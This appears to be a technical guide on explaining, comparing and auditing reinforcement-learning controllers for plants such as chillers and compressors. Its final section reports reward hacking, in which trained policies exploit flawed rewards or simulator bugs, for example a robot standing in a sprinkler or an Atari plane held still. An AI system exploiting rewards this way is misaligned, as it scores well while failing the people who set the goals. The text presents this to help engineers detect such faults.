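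Juozapaitis and colleagues show the consequences in a small grid world, where reaching a treasure chest ends the game and a bar of gold lies among some cliffs. From the cell just below the treasure, HRA kept walking into a wall. One of its values was calculated as if it would collect the gold next, and another as if it would take the treasure next, so any action that kept the game going seemed to earn both. Someone looking only at the total values would not have found the cause.

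Another method, SARSA, estimates the value of the policy that the program follows during training, which includes random exploratory actions. In a compressor's controller, the wear value would include wear from random starts that the installed controller never makes.

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that their own rule converges to the correct values if the program stores them in a table and tries every action in every state often enough. This guarantee does not extend to a plant controller with continuous measurements. Their neural-network version came very close to the exact values in the grid world, but each cell had its own input and the networks were linear, so this was nearly the same as using a table.

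Engineers can also use the separate values to find mistakes in the reward. They often add shaping rewards to guide training towards behaviour they expect to be useful. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the shaping rewards for speed and distance from the pad dominated decisions close to the ground, while the penalty for crashing had hardly any influence. A plant's reward might similarly contain a small bonus for staying near the old controller's setpoints. If that bonus decides whether a compressor starts, the controller isn't balancing the goals as the goal register specifies.

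Some errors show up in the sign of a value. In Lunar Lander, HRA gave large positive values to penalties, although a penalty can only lower the total. The researchers traced the error to the training algorithm, which produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them. An auditor can check for this error without understanding the network, by looking for penalties with positive values.

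Even a correct value covers only what its reward term measures. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026) describes a heat-pump controller whose reward charges €0.0133 for each compressor start, in the same currency as electricity. The paper points out that the controller can avoid this charge by never running the compressor or by running it continuously. A wear value of zero could therefore mean either, and the energy value would be needed to tell them apart.

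Many learned controllers come from actor-critic training, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their values to guide the first. The installed controller may therefore choose an action that doesn't have the highest estimated value. Before using these estimates to explain a decision, the engineer should check that the chosen action has the highest one.

### When each cost is expected

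A service value of −1.6 doesn't tell the operator whether the pressure will fall in five minutes or in an hour. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split a value by time instead. They define $O_h(s,a)$ as the expected outcome $h$ steps after the controller takes action $a$, so that

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{h}\,O_h(s,a)$$

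The outcome can be the whole reward, one term of it, or an event such as a compressor start. For an event, $O_h$ is the probability that it occurs at step $h$. In the compressor example, the service penalty for waiting might fall almost entirely between 20 and 40 minutes from now, when the next shift begins. An operator who knows that the shift has been cancelled would have good reason to trust the decision to wait.

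To learn these outcomes, Ruggeri and colleagues train a separate value $Q_h$ for each horizon, covering only the first $h$ steps. The program moves each $Q_h(s,a)$ towards

$$r+\gamma\,Q_{h-1}(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the outcome just observed and $a'$ is the action that the policy would choose next. Subtracting one horizon from the next then isolates a single step:

$$O_h=\frac{Q_{h+1}-Q_h}{\gamma^{h}}$$

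The training data can come from a different policy that tries more actions, so the method can estimate the outcomes of actions the controller would not choose. An operator needs these estimates to compare starting with waiting. Recording what happens $h$ steps after each action would require data from the controller's own policy, which may never try the alternative.

An explanation can cover only a finite horizon. At the earlier discount factor of 0.99 per five-minute step, a one-hour explanation could leave out most of the value, while a one-day explanation leaves out very little. But dividing by $\gamma^h$ makes errors in the estimates about 18 times larger at the end of that day. Because the horizon is finite, the engineer can avoid this by training the explanation with a discount factor of 1, even if the controller used 0.99.

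Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi that must collect and deliver a passenger without running out of fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. With 10 units, the method predicted that the taxi would most likely collect the passenger after four or five steps and deliver them after nine or ten. With 9 units, it predicted that the taxi would refuel first and start collecting passengers only from step 18. The comparison shows that the policy switches to refuelling first between 10 and 9 units. The method also showed a risk of running out of fuel with 10 units, which an engineer could reduce by raising the penalty for running out.

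The researchers could calculate the exact outcomes for this small problem. The mean squared errors were below 0.001, but errors in the predicted probabilities reached 0.28 for actions that the policy chose and 0.78 for other actions. Most errors were underestimates. The paper concludes that the explanations are reliable, which is fair on average, but an operator sees one explanation at a time. The method can be most wrong when an operator asks about an action not taken, such as "why not start now?" In a real plant, the exact probabilities are unknown, so nobody can check for such errors in the same way.

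### Simulating the alternative

With a simulator, the engineer can run the alternative action and compare the results. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets users ask for such comparisons in ordinary language. The researchers tested it on a simulated process with four connected tanks, in which two pumps must keep the lower two tanks at their target levels. The reward penalizes the squared error in each of these levels and, much more lightly, abrupt changes in the pumps.

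A language model, GPT-4.1 in the main version, fills five roles. The coordinator chooses a tool to answer the question, and the coder writes any program the tool needs. The evaluator and the debugger look for mistakes, and the explainer describes the resulting charts in a few sentences.

One tool uses SHAP to score how much each measurement contributed to the action. With another, the coder rewrites the reward function to return each term separately, and the tool then simulates the controller's next steps and adds up the terms. This produces a reward decomposition over time without retraining the controller. In one case, it showed that the controller sharply adjusted the pumps to reduce the error in tank 2, then brought both levels towards their targets.

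The remaining tools simulate three kinds of counterfactual, and the original controller takes over again after the chosen period:

- **A different action.** The user can ask what would happen if pump 1 ran at 2.5 volts from second 4,000 to second 4,200.
- **A different manner.** For "more conservative" behaviour, the tool smooths the original sequence of actions. With a smoothing factor of 0.3, each new action moves only 30% of the way from the last one towards the original action.
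- **A different policy.** The coder can write a simple rule, such as one that switches each pump between 8 volts and 1 volt depending on whether its tank is too low.

In one test, the level in tank 1 first moved away from its target, and the user asked why the controller did not take the opposite action. The simulation showed that the opposite action would correct tank 1 immediately but push tank 2 further in the wrong direction, and that control would be worse overall. An operator watching only tank 1 would miss this trade-off.

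Kim and colleagues report that the system matched 96.7% of questions to the right tool. In their detailed results, from 90 questions repeated ten times, accuracy was 97.5% when the instructions included examples and 96.6% when they did not. With the smallest model tested, it was 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. Most mistakes involved requests such as "keep the same action", which fit more than one kind of counterfactual.

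These percentages measure only the choice of tool. Kim and colleagues judged the explanations by inspecting examples, so there is no comparable figure for how often the text was right. In a supplement, they note that some SHAP results differ slightly from those in the main paper because they corrected an error in the SHAP code. They say the correction doesn't affect their conclusions, but the error shows that a language model can write a fluent explanation of an incorrect chart.

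The decomposition and the counterfactuals also depend on the simulator. If it underestimates how fast a tank drains, every alternative that lets the level fall will look safer than it is. Kim and colleagues trained and explained their controller on the same simulated process, so their results don't show how reliable the explanations would be in a plant that differs from its model. The simulation also covers only the most probable future. If a compressor had a 5% chance of tripping during the next hour, such a simulation would omit the trip, whereas Ruggeri and colleagues' method could report its probability.

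### Testing how the action responds to inputs

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a controller for the compressed-air system of a tool factory. The system has three 30 kW compressors, two with variable speed and one that can only be on or off. The reward is

$$R=-(C_{\text{energy}}+P_{\text{pressure}}+P_{\text{switching}})$$

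where $C_{\text{energy}}$ is the cost of electricity, $P_{\text{pressure}}$ is a penalty based on the pressure in the tank, and $P_{\text{switching}}$ applies when the fixed-speed compressor switches more often than its manufacturer allows. In a simulation of one representative day with real demand data, the controller used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing controller. It did so by running at a lower average pressure. Bezold and colleagues leave tests over more days to future work.

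They explain the controller in three ways. In the perturbation tests, they fixed the pressure, varied the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor, and recorded the controller's output. With one compressor, the output rose smoothly with demand, and with three it rose in steps as more compressors started. Tests like these are easy to understand and need no theory, but they cover only the conditions the engineer chooses. The fixed pressures ranged from 7.9 to 8.3 bar in a system with an upper limit of 8 bar, so the tests could not show what the controller does when pressure is low.

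The gradient of the controller's output with respect to an input measures how much the output changes when that input changes slightly. In one study, pressure had the most influence when the size of each gradient was averaged over 800 random states. Because this average uses absolute values, a faulty controller that raised its output as pressure rose could get the same average as one that lowered it. If the controller can only turn a compressor on or off, the gradient can also be zero everywhere except at the point where it switches.

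SHAP does show whether each input raised or lowered the output. It starts from the average output over a set of background states, then adds the actual inputs one at a time and records how the output changes. Each input's effect can depend on the order in which the inputs are added, so SHAP averages over all orders. Suppose the average output is 50%. Adding the actual pressure alone raises it to 70%, adding the forecast alone raises it to 60%, and adding both raises it to 90%. Pressure contributes 20 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is 25. The forecast's value is 15, and the two together account for the rise from 50% to 90%.

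In the SHAP analysis, low pressure and high forecast demand raised the controller's output, while high pressure and low demand reduced it. SHAP and the gradients mostly identified the same inputs as important, but for one version of the controller, only SHAP ranked the level of compressor 1 above the first demand forecast.

Bezold and colleagues calculated SHAP values for the sum of all the compressors' outputs. These values help explain the total air supply, but they don't show how the controller divides the work among the compressors. Suppose one controller shares the load evenly and another always runs compressor 1 first. If their total outputs are the same in every state, their SHAP values will be the same too, although the second controller will wear out compressor 1 much sooner.

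The researchers also applied SHAP to a controller after only five training iterations. The most influential input was the level of compressor 1, ahead of both pressure and demand. They call this an incorrect identification and conclude that attributions are meaningful only if the controller has learned a plausible policy. For an auditor, that conclusion is too strong. A barely trained controller may really respond most to the wrong input, in which case SHAP has described a bad policy accurately and the unusual ranking is a useful warning. The danger is in assuming that a controller with a plausible ranking must have the right goals.

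### A goal missing from the reward

The pressure penalty that Bezold and colleagues print is

$$P_{\text{pressure}}=\alpha\,\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{p_{\text{actual}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}-1\right)$$

where $p_{\text{actual}}$ is the pressure in the tank, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference pressure and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. If the pressure is 10% above the reference, the penalty is $0.1\alpha$. If it is 10% below, the penalty is zero. By contrast, the reward for a building controller in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) penalizes temperatures below 20 °C as well as above 26 °C.

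Bezold and colleagues write that the penalty discourages deviations from the reference, and they mention a permissible pressure range. But they give no penalty for low pressure, no hard limit and no rule that ends a training episode when pressure drops too far. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) points out that a learned controller maximises the reward exactly as written. With the printed reward, the best policy would be to switch everything off, because all three costs would be zero once the pressure had fallen to the reference.

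The trained controller did not behave like this. At the minimum pressure, SHAP showed a strong push towards more output. The code may contain a term the paper leaves out, the printed formula may be wrong, or the simulator may handle low pressure in a way the paper doesn't describe. The SHAP values cannot distinguish between these explanations.

No refinement of SHAP, gradients or perturbation tests would solve this, because these methods use only the policy and a set of states, and different rewards can lead to the same policy. A bar for "pressure" shows that the controller responds to pressure, but not whether the reward penalizes low pressure, high pressure or both.

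Reward decomposition would have helped here. If the training code matched the printed formula, the pressure value of an action that led only to low pressure would be zero. A negative value would show that the code differed from the formula. An auditor could also compare the list of reward terms with the goal register, row by row, but would need further tests to find out whether a missing term harms the plant.

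### Choosing a method by the access available

An auditor often has to use whatever the vendor will provide.

| Method | Access needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | Reward code, plus the learned values for each goal or a way to estimate them | The values may describe a different policy from the installed one |
| Temporal decomposition | The policy, a definition of each outcome, and data that include other actions | Errors can be large for actions that the controller didn't take |
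| Simulated counterfactuals | The policy and a simulator, plus the reward code to split the result by reward term | The simulator may be wrong or omit rare events |
| SHAP | A copy of the policy that the auditor can run, and background states | The scores depend on the background states, which may include impossible combinations |
| Gradients | The network itself | Averages of absolute values hide the direction |
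| Perturbation tests | A copy of the policy that the auditor can run | They miss behaviour outside the tested range |

If the vendor provides only a sealed copy of the controller, the auditor can still run perturbation tests and calculate SHAP values. With a simulator, the auditor can also compare the energy use, minutes of low pressure and starts that follow from different actions. The auditor can take these measures from the goal register even if the reward is secret. The results show the consequences of a decision, including those for goals that the reward omits, but they don't show that the controller took those goals into account.

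Logs alone are much weaker evidence. A deterministic controller always takes the same action in the same state, so its log contains no examples of the alternative. Ruggeri and colleagues' proof that their values converge requires data in which every action occurs repeatedly in every state. Logs from the old controller, or from periods when operators took over, may fill some of the gaps if the plant has not changed much since.

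Other methods for explaining trade-offs are at an early stage. *TREX* (Rajapakse, 2026) notes that most explanation methods assume a single reward, and proposes tracing a controller's trade-offs to the recorded trajectories that shaped them. The tests so far involve simulated robots. There is also little evidence about which method works best. Saulières reviewed 238 works on explaining RL, and only 55 of them compared their explanations with those of another method.

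The engineer can at least test the chosen method on the plant's own controller. Values for energy and wear are predictions, so they should match the log over the following days if the engineer discounts the logged data in the same way. If the values imply two starts a day and the log shows nine, they describe a different policy, and the engineer shouldn't use them to explain this one.

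## Comparing alternative policies and choosing one

An operator may understand exactly why the controller starts a chiller at two o'clock and still think the plant is running the wrong policy. Someone has to choose the policy before the controller acts on it, and choosing requires at least two policies to compare.

A plant may have to make this choice more than once. In *Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning for Reconfigurable Adaptive Optimal Control of Manufacturing Processes*, Dornheim and Link (2018) observed that engineers often don't know how important each goal is when they design a controller, and that a goal's importance can change with production conditions. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same problem and gives the example of a robot that should move fast when energy is abundant and carefully when it is scarce.

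### Producing a set of policies

The simplest method is to retrain the controller with different weights. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a simulated house in Brussels with underfloor heating from a heat pump. The controller has to save electricity and keep the temperature within a band. They tried twelve weights on discomfort, from 0.02 to 2, in an MPC controller and two learned ones. Once the objective's scaling is undone, a weight of $w$ means that the controller will use up to $4w$ kWh to avoid one degree-hour of discomfort, so the weights correspond to limits of 0.08 to 8 kWh.

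Testing a new weight with MPC requires changing one number and running another simulation. For each learned controller, every weight needed a 128-trial search for good training settings, then five training runs. Each run covered 1.2 million steps, or about 34 years of simulated operation. An engineer who skips the search risks comparing a well-trained policy with a badly trained one and mistaking the difference for a trade-off.

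Energy use changed mainly between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4. Only five of the twelve weights fall in that range, so an engineer with these results should train a few more policies there. Towards the higher weights, the energy needed to avoid one more degree-hour grew about a hundredfold.

Liebeskind and colleagues also built versions that were meant to treat the temperature band as a hard constraint. Because the house has no cooling, no controller can always stay within the band, so these versions in effect used a very large weight. They used between 7% and 33% more energy than the versions with a weight of 2, whereas the three algorithms differed by at most 2% at that weight. A manager who insists on a "hard" comfort limit has therefore picked a policy at the expensive end of the front, perhaps without seeing the others. (The results cover six weeks of simulated weather outside summer,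 and the MPC controller had exact forecasts.)

The same weights can give a different balance in another building. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for controllers in thousands of simulated buildings, therefore scales each term by the building type and the performance of a baseline policy. A company with ten plants should still check the trade-off in each.

Another method trains a single policy that takes the weights as an input. *AMOR* (2025), which controls the movements of characters and robots, samples many weightings during training and gives them to the policy along with the state, so the user can later change the weights without retraining. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a single network for all weightings can perform poorly when the goals conflict. In a plant, anyone with access to the weights could also change the approved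 balance, so the engineer should restrict the input to tested weightings.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of policies, changes them and discards those that another policy dominates. For each policy not yet on the Pareto front, *PA2D-MORL* (2026) calculates a direction of change that improves every goal at once, so the engineer doesn't have to supply weights first.

For a controller based on MPC, *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control* (2025) fits a statistical model of how the controller's settings affect each goal. It then tries the settings that the model predicts will most increase the hypervolume, which is the size of the region of outcomes that the set of policies dominates, measured from a fixed, poor reference point. The hypervolume is useful for comparing two sets, but it gives no reason to prefer one policy over another within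 a set.

### Reading the chart

A chart of the set shows each policy as a point, with one axis for each goal. The slope between two neighbouring points shows how much one goal worsens for each unit of improvement in the other. If saving the next degree-hour takes a hundred times as much energy as saving the first, the curve has an obvious bend.

The chart leaves out any goal without an axis, and few people can read a chart with more than three axes. One way to reduce the number of axes is to turn a goal into a limit. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* recommends this for indoor air quality, which removes one weight from the trade-off. It adds that the ventilation requirement then holds whatever the learned policy does, but this is true only if something outside the policy enforces the limit.

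Each point is usually an average over a test period, so it can hide a very bad day. Two points close together may also swap places if the engineer retrains both policies with different random seeds. The chart should show the spread between training runs and, for goals with a daily limit, the worst day.

Gaps in the front are harder to interpret because a gap may mean either that no good compromise exists or that the weighted sum skipped one, as it skips policy C in the earlier cooling plant example. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that specially designed comparisons can recover the skipped policies. A simpler test is to train a policy with one goal capped at a value in the middle of the gap.

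### Describing what each alternative gains and loses

A chart with 80 points gives a manager too much to compare. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, select a few alternatives to the chosen policy and describe each by its gains and losses.

Their explanation begins with the chosen policy's expected result on each goal, in units that people understand. Where a goal has no standard unit, the explanation counts events. In one of their examples, a robot drives through a building and may intrude on people. The explanation gives the number of places where the robot would be "somewhat intrusive", because people wouldn't know what a total intrusiveness of 7.3 meant.

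The program then looks for one alternative per goal. To improve goal $i$, it searches for the policy $\pi'$ that solves

$$\min_{\pi'}\;\sum_{j\ne i}k_jJ_j(\pi')+k_i'J_i(\pi')\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\pi')\le J_i(\pi)-\delta_i$$

where $\pi$ is the chosen policy, $J_j$ is the expected total for goal $j$, $k_j$ is its weight, $k_i'$ is a small weight and $\delta_i$ is the least improvement that counts. If no policy can improve the goal, the explanation states that it already has its best possible value. A very small $\delta_i$ tends to return a near copy of the chosen policy, which teaches the reader little, so Sukkerd and colleagues suggest asking for a larger improvement and accepting a smaller one if necessary.

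The same cooling plant runs policy B, with 9,000 kWh, 2 degree-hours and 10 starts a day. No policy uses less electricity. With starts capped at 6 a day, the search finds C, which has the lowest cost on the other goals, at 9,600 kWh and 1 degree-hour. The explanation would be that C makes four fewer starts and keeps the rooms cooler but uses 600 kWh more. At the plant's charges, the improvements are worth 40 and the extra electricity costs 60, so the controller runs B. An owner who values the improvements at more than 60 can ask for C.

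For learned policies, the engineer can pick alternatives from a set of already trained policies. *Relationship Explainable Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Explainability Generation* (2019) used the same format of gains and losses to compare the current policy with alternatives sampled around it.

### Does it help people judge a policy?

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded seven whose answers showed they had misunderstood the task. Each participant received a made-up set of priorities in dollars, such as $1 per second of travel time, and saw three routes that a delivery robot proposed. They judged whether each route was the best available for those priorities and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. The robot's priorities matched the participant's in about half the cases. The 49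 people in the control group saw the route and its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. The 50 in the other group also saw one to three alternatives with explanations.

The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. The paper's discussion describes this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which is a mistake, because odds are not probabilities. The published model implies these probabilities for a typical participant and question:

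| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's priorities match | 68% | 89% |
| Robot's priorities differ | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people noticed that the robot had the wrong priorities slightly less than half the time, yet they were just as confident as when it had the right ones. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points on average, but people who saw them still missed the wrong priorities a quarter of the time.

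The improvement may have come more from seeing the alternatives than from the wording of the explanations. Participants with explanations could calculate the cost of each alternative and compare it with that of the robot's route, so a plain table might have worked as well. They also had exact prices for every goal, which plant managers rarely have, and were not asked to judge an industrial process.

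### Similar scores, different behaviour

A policy's score is a total over many steps, so policies that behave differently can have the same score. For example, one policy might start a chiller six times in two hours, and another might spread the six starts over the day. *Interpretability by Design for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that the relation between scores and a policy's parameters is generally not unique. A manager who chooses from scores alone may therefore get unexpected behaviour.

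Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, group policies by both outcome and behaviour. To represent a policy's behaviour, they run it 50 times and pick the five states where the choice of action matters most, measured by the difference between the highest and lowest action values. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for ways to group policies with similar scores, similar behaviour or both, and the user chooses which to emphasise.

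This approach was tested on four simulated tasks, including driving a car on a motorway. For the car, 1,000 weightings of speed, collisions and keeping to the right left 12 policies after filtering. Grouping the policies by score gave very different results from grouping them by behaviour, with agreement mostly close to chance. Three fast policies had similar scores, but the videos showed that two overtook flexibly and the third always kept a long distance from the car in front.

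The evolutionary algorithm produced a clearly better range of groupings than a standard clustering method in one task, a slightly better one in two and a marginally worse one in the fourth. The study involved no users. Osika and colleagues suggest showing non-technical decision makers only one representative of each group and giving analysts the full set. A single representative of the three fast cars would have hidden the difference that the researchers found by watching them. The study's measure of behaviour also compares the five important states in order, so two policies with the same states in a different order would appear to behave differently.

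In June 2026, Mone and colleagues, a group that includes Osika, published a method that doesn't need action values. It has three steps:

1. Train a set of policies and record 50 runs of each.
2. Use a neural network to compress each run's states and actions into three numbers, placing similar runs close together, and average the numbers for each policy.
3. Compare distances between policies in score with distances in behaviour, then watch videos of the pairs that are close in score but far apart in behaviour.

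Continuity and trustworthiness summarise how well the distances between policies' scores agree with the distances between their behaviours, and both are close to 1 when the agreement is good. Continuity falls when policies with similar scores behave differently, and trustworthiness falls when policies that behave alike have different scores.

| Test environment | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
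| Submarine, treasure on both sides | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Submarine, treasure along one curve | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Two-legged running robot, 80 policies | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| One-legged hopping robot, 160 policies | 0.945 | 0.951 |

The first submarine can go left or right for a similar return, and the method separated the two behaviours correctly. The hopping robot is the more important result for an auditor because it shows that two neighbouring policies can behave differently even when the measures are high on average. The method flagged two such policies that looked plainly different on video, one lunging forward and the other staying upright. For the running robot, the researchers could hardly see a difference between the policies they picked out.

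The averaging in the second step could cause problems in a plant. A policy that behaves differently in summer and winter would end up between those two behaviours, perhaps next to a policy that does neither. Engineers should therefore compare runs from the same season and load. The method also doesn't show whether a difference matters, and Mone and colleagues leave that judgement to people who know the deployment.

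### Tracing the balance to particular behaviour

An engineer who knows that two policies behave differently can then use TREX, which Rajapakse published in March 2026, to find which behaviour shifts the balance between goals. TREX records runs of a trained policy at a given weighting, cuts them into overlapping 20-step segments and clusters similar segments. It then trains one copy of the policy on all the segments and, for each cluster, another copy on everything except that cluster. If leaving out a cluster improves one goal and worsens another, the behaviour in that cluster probably helps to set the balance.

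The tests used three simulated robots. In the clearest case, a running robot gave equal weight to speed and saving energy. Removing the first cluster raised its speed score by 34% and lowered its energy-saving score by 15%. These scores, from the paper's table, fit its description of the videos, which showed small, slow hops in that cluster. The paper's discussion instead reports that removing the cluster saved energy and reduced speed. Removing another cluster lowered the speed score by 29% and raised the energy-saving score by 11%. When speed had three quarters of the weight, no removal changed either score by more than 5%.

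TREX explains the copies, which can differ from the original policy. In one test with a swimming robot, the copy trained on all the segments travelled 36% further than the original. The largest effect of any removal in that test was 28%, which is smaller than this imitation error. The summary scores also can't be compared between robots, because the running robot's scores leave out the weights that the other two robots' scores include.

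For a plant, the developers would first have to show that the copy's energy use, service and wear differ from the original's by much less than the effects they report. They should then repeat the training several times and also remove random segments of the same total size, to show that the loss of data alone doesn't cause the shift. The segments would also need to be long enough for the plant. With five-minute steps, 20 steps last 100 minutes, which is too short to contain both a night of ice-making and the afternoon that benefits from it. Removing a cluster might also remove every example of a heatwave, and the copy would then perform badly for reasons unrelated to trade-offs.

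An engineer with a simulator can test the suspected behaviour more directly by forbidding it in the original controller and seeing how the scores change. TREX might still help the engineer choose which behaviour to forbid.

### A selection procedure

Suppose the cooling plant's engineer has trained six policies and run each through a simulated year not used for training or tuning. The results below are invented. The goal register sets upper limits of 300,000 kWh a month, 2 degree-hours a day and 6 starts a day.

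| Policy | Electricity, highest month (kWh) | Degree-hours, worst day | Starts, worst day |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 262,000 | 3.1 | 9 |
| Q | 271,000 | 1.9 | 6 |
| R | 272,000 | 1.8 | 6 |
| S | 284,000 | 1.0 | 5 |
| T | 298,000 | 0.4 | 4 |
| U | 307,000 | 0.0 | 3 |

**The engineer should remove any policy that breaks a limit.** P is too warm and starts the chillers too often, and U uses too much electricity. The engineer should judge daily limits by the worst day, as here, and leave a margin for errors in the simulator. T is only 2,000 kWh below the limit, so it would exceed the limit if the simulator underestimated electricity use by 1%.

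**The engineer should shortlist three or four policies.** Here, four are left. With a larger set, the engineer should first drop the dominated policies, then pick some whose scores differ widely and add any that score close to one of these but behave differently. It also helps to show the current controller next to the shortlist.

Operators and maintenance staff choose specific situations in which to compare the policies, such as an afternoon of broken cloud, the hottest day of the year, a Monday morning after the plant has been off, and the loss of one chiller. For each situation, they check the temperatures, setpoints and starts hour by hour. Q and R look almost identical in the table, but suppose that on the cloudy afternoon Q starts the same chiller four times in 90 minutes, while R spreads its starts over the day. The register limits starts per day but not the time between them, so the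 maintenance manager rejects Q and adds a row for it.

The remaining trade-offs are between cost, degree-hours and starts. At €0.10 per kWh, S costs up to €1,200 a month more than R and saves 0.8 degree-hours and one start on the worst day. T costs up to €1,400 a month more than S and saves another 0.6 degree-hours and one more start.

The record of the decision should name the person who made it and give their reasons, the policies they saw, the software version, the test data and any objections. It should also list the events that reopen the choice, such as a new tariff or a chiller replacement. If the plant will use one policy in summer and another in winter, both policies and the rule that switches between them need approval.

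### When the managers disagree

Research on policy sets offers little help here. Osika and colleagues distinguish decision makers by their technical skill, but not by what they stand to lose. Managers in a factory may disagree about which policy is best and each be right about their own budget. The energy manager will tend to prefer a policy that saves electricity, the maintenance manager one with few starts, and the production manager one that never interrupts supply.

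Averaging the managers' proposed weights gives each of them a reason to exaggerate. At the compressed-air station, the choice of policy changes at about €0.12 and €0.39 per start. If the energy manager proposes €0.05 and the maintenance manager €0.50, the average is about €0.28, which selects the middle policy. If the maintenance manager claims €1.00 instead, the average rises to about €0.53, which selects the policy with the fewest starts.

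The person responsible for all the competing goals, usually the plant manager, should make the final choice. The other managers keep authority over their own limits in the register, so none of them has to accept a policy that breaks their limits. However, this gives each manager an incentive to tighten a limit until only their preferred policy remains. The plant manager can discourage this by asking, before approving each limit, how much it would add in euros and in degree-hours or starts.

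Some disagreements are about facts, such as how many starts a compressor survives, and repair records or a trial may settle them. Others are about who pays. If policy S adds €1,200 to the electricity bill but saves €2,000 in repairs, the energy manager may oppose it only because the bill comes out of the energy budget. Moving €1,200 from the repair budget to the energy budget would remove that objection without changing the controller.

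## Detecting a wrongly specified objective

An objective is misspecified when the policy that scores best on it is not what the people responsible for the plant want. RL researchers call it reward hacking when a trained policy scores well by exploiting this mismatch. All the policies on a shortlist can have the same fault, because the engineer trained them on the same reward terms. For example, if no term covers the time between starts, no choice of weights will teach a policy to space them out.

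### Six kinds of fault

| Fault | Plant example | Visible symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Missing goal | No term for using the chillers evenly | One hour meter runs far ahead of the others |
| Poor proxy | The reward pays for equal running hours in order to limit wear | Running hours are equal, but starts multiply |
| Wrong weight | Unmet cooling costs less than filling the cold store | The store is empty before a hot afternoon |
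| Wrong time scale | The reward charges for a worn bearing only when it fails, weeks later | Doubling the repair charge doesn't reduce starts |
| Limit with a loophole | Switching is free up to an hourly allowance | The controller uses the whole allowance every hour |
| Sensor that can be satisfied alone | The room sensor hangs beside an air vent | The reading is on target, but people complain |

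Most missing goals can be found by comparing the objective with the goal register. An objective can also include only part of a goal. For example, the compressed-air reward, as printed, does not penalize low pressure. A wrong time scale is usually caused by discounting.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Co-Design and Operation of Chiller and Thermal Energy Storage* (2026) points out that a learned controller won't avoid a cooling shortage if the penalty is no greater than the cost of charging the cold store. If storing a unit of cooling costs €0.06 and the penalty for a unit of unmet cooling is €0.05, the controller leaves the store empty every night. If the penalty is €0.07, it fills the store.

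The hourly allowance comes from Bezold and colleagues. In their version, it refills a little at each step. If the allowance were six switches an hour, a compressor could switch 144 times a day without penalty. That may be fine for a motor that only needs time to cool between starts, but not for a part that wears a little with every start.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a toy example of the sensor fault. A robot has to water tomatoes, but it also earns reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

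A reward that measures the wrong quantity may do more harm than one with the wrong weights. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards for simulated tasks in traffic control, COVID-19 response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained policies on each faulty reward and scored them on the intended one. By their count, the intended score dropped in five of the nine cases. Three of the four rewards that measured the wrong quantity caused a drop, but only one of the four with wrong weights did. The fifth drop came from the remaining reward, which measured traffic in too small an area. Nine invented cases can't establish how common each fault is in plants, but they are a reason to check what each term measures before fine-tuning its weight.

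The fault may also lie in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from training environments with too few constraints, but calls the boundary fuzzy. In the Atari game, some of Pan and colleagues' policies used a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it survived without shooting and so scored well. A plant simulator that left out the energy a chiller needs to start would have a similar flaw, because rapid switching would appear to use no extra energy. The engineer would then need to correct the simulator rather than the reward.

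### The chillers that switched every five minutes

Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a simulated cooling plant with two chillers. The plant needs one chiller at all times, and its operators want to use both equally and switch between them every few hours. Each simulated run lasts 12 hours, in steps of five minutes. With the paper's weights, the reward at each step is

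$$R = 30\,h^5 - 25\,\mathbb{I}(n\ne 1) + 4\,p^2 - 2\,c^2$$

The balance $h$ is 1 if both chillers have run for the same time since the start of the run and 0 if only one has run. The second term is a penalty of 25 when the number of running chillers $n$ is not one. Without it, the controller could balance the hours by running both chillers all day. In the third term, $p=1/(w/1000+1)$, where $w$ is the power drawn, and $c$ is the number of degrees Fahrenheit outside a temperature band.

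The paper prints the temperature term with a minus sign in this formula and a plus sign in the reward for one of its agents. A plus sign would pay the controller for overheating the building, so the term must be a penalty. The balance is the normalised entropy of the chillers' shares of running time,

$$h=-\frac{1}{\log 2}\,(q_1\log q_1+q_2\log q_2)$$

The printed formula divides each chiller's time by the other chillers' time, which would give two equally used chillers a balance of zero. Instead, $q_1$ and $q_2$ have to be shares of the total time.

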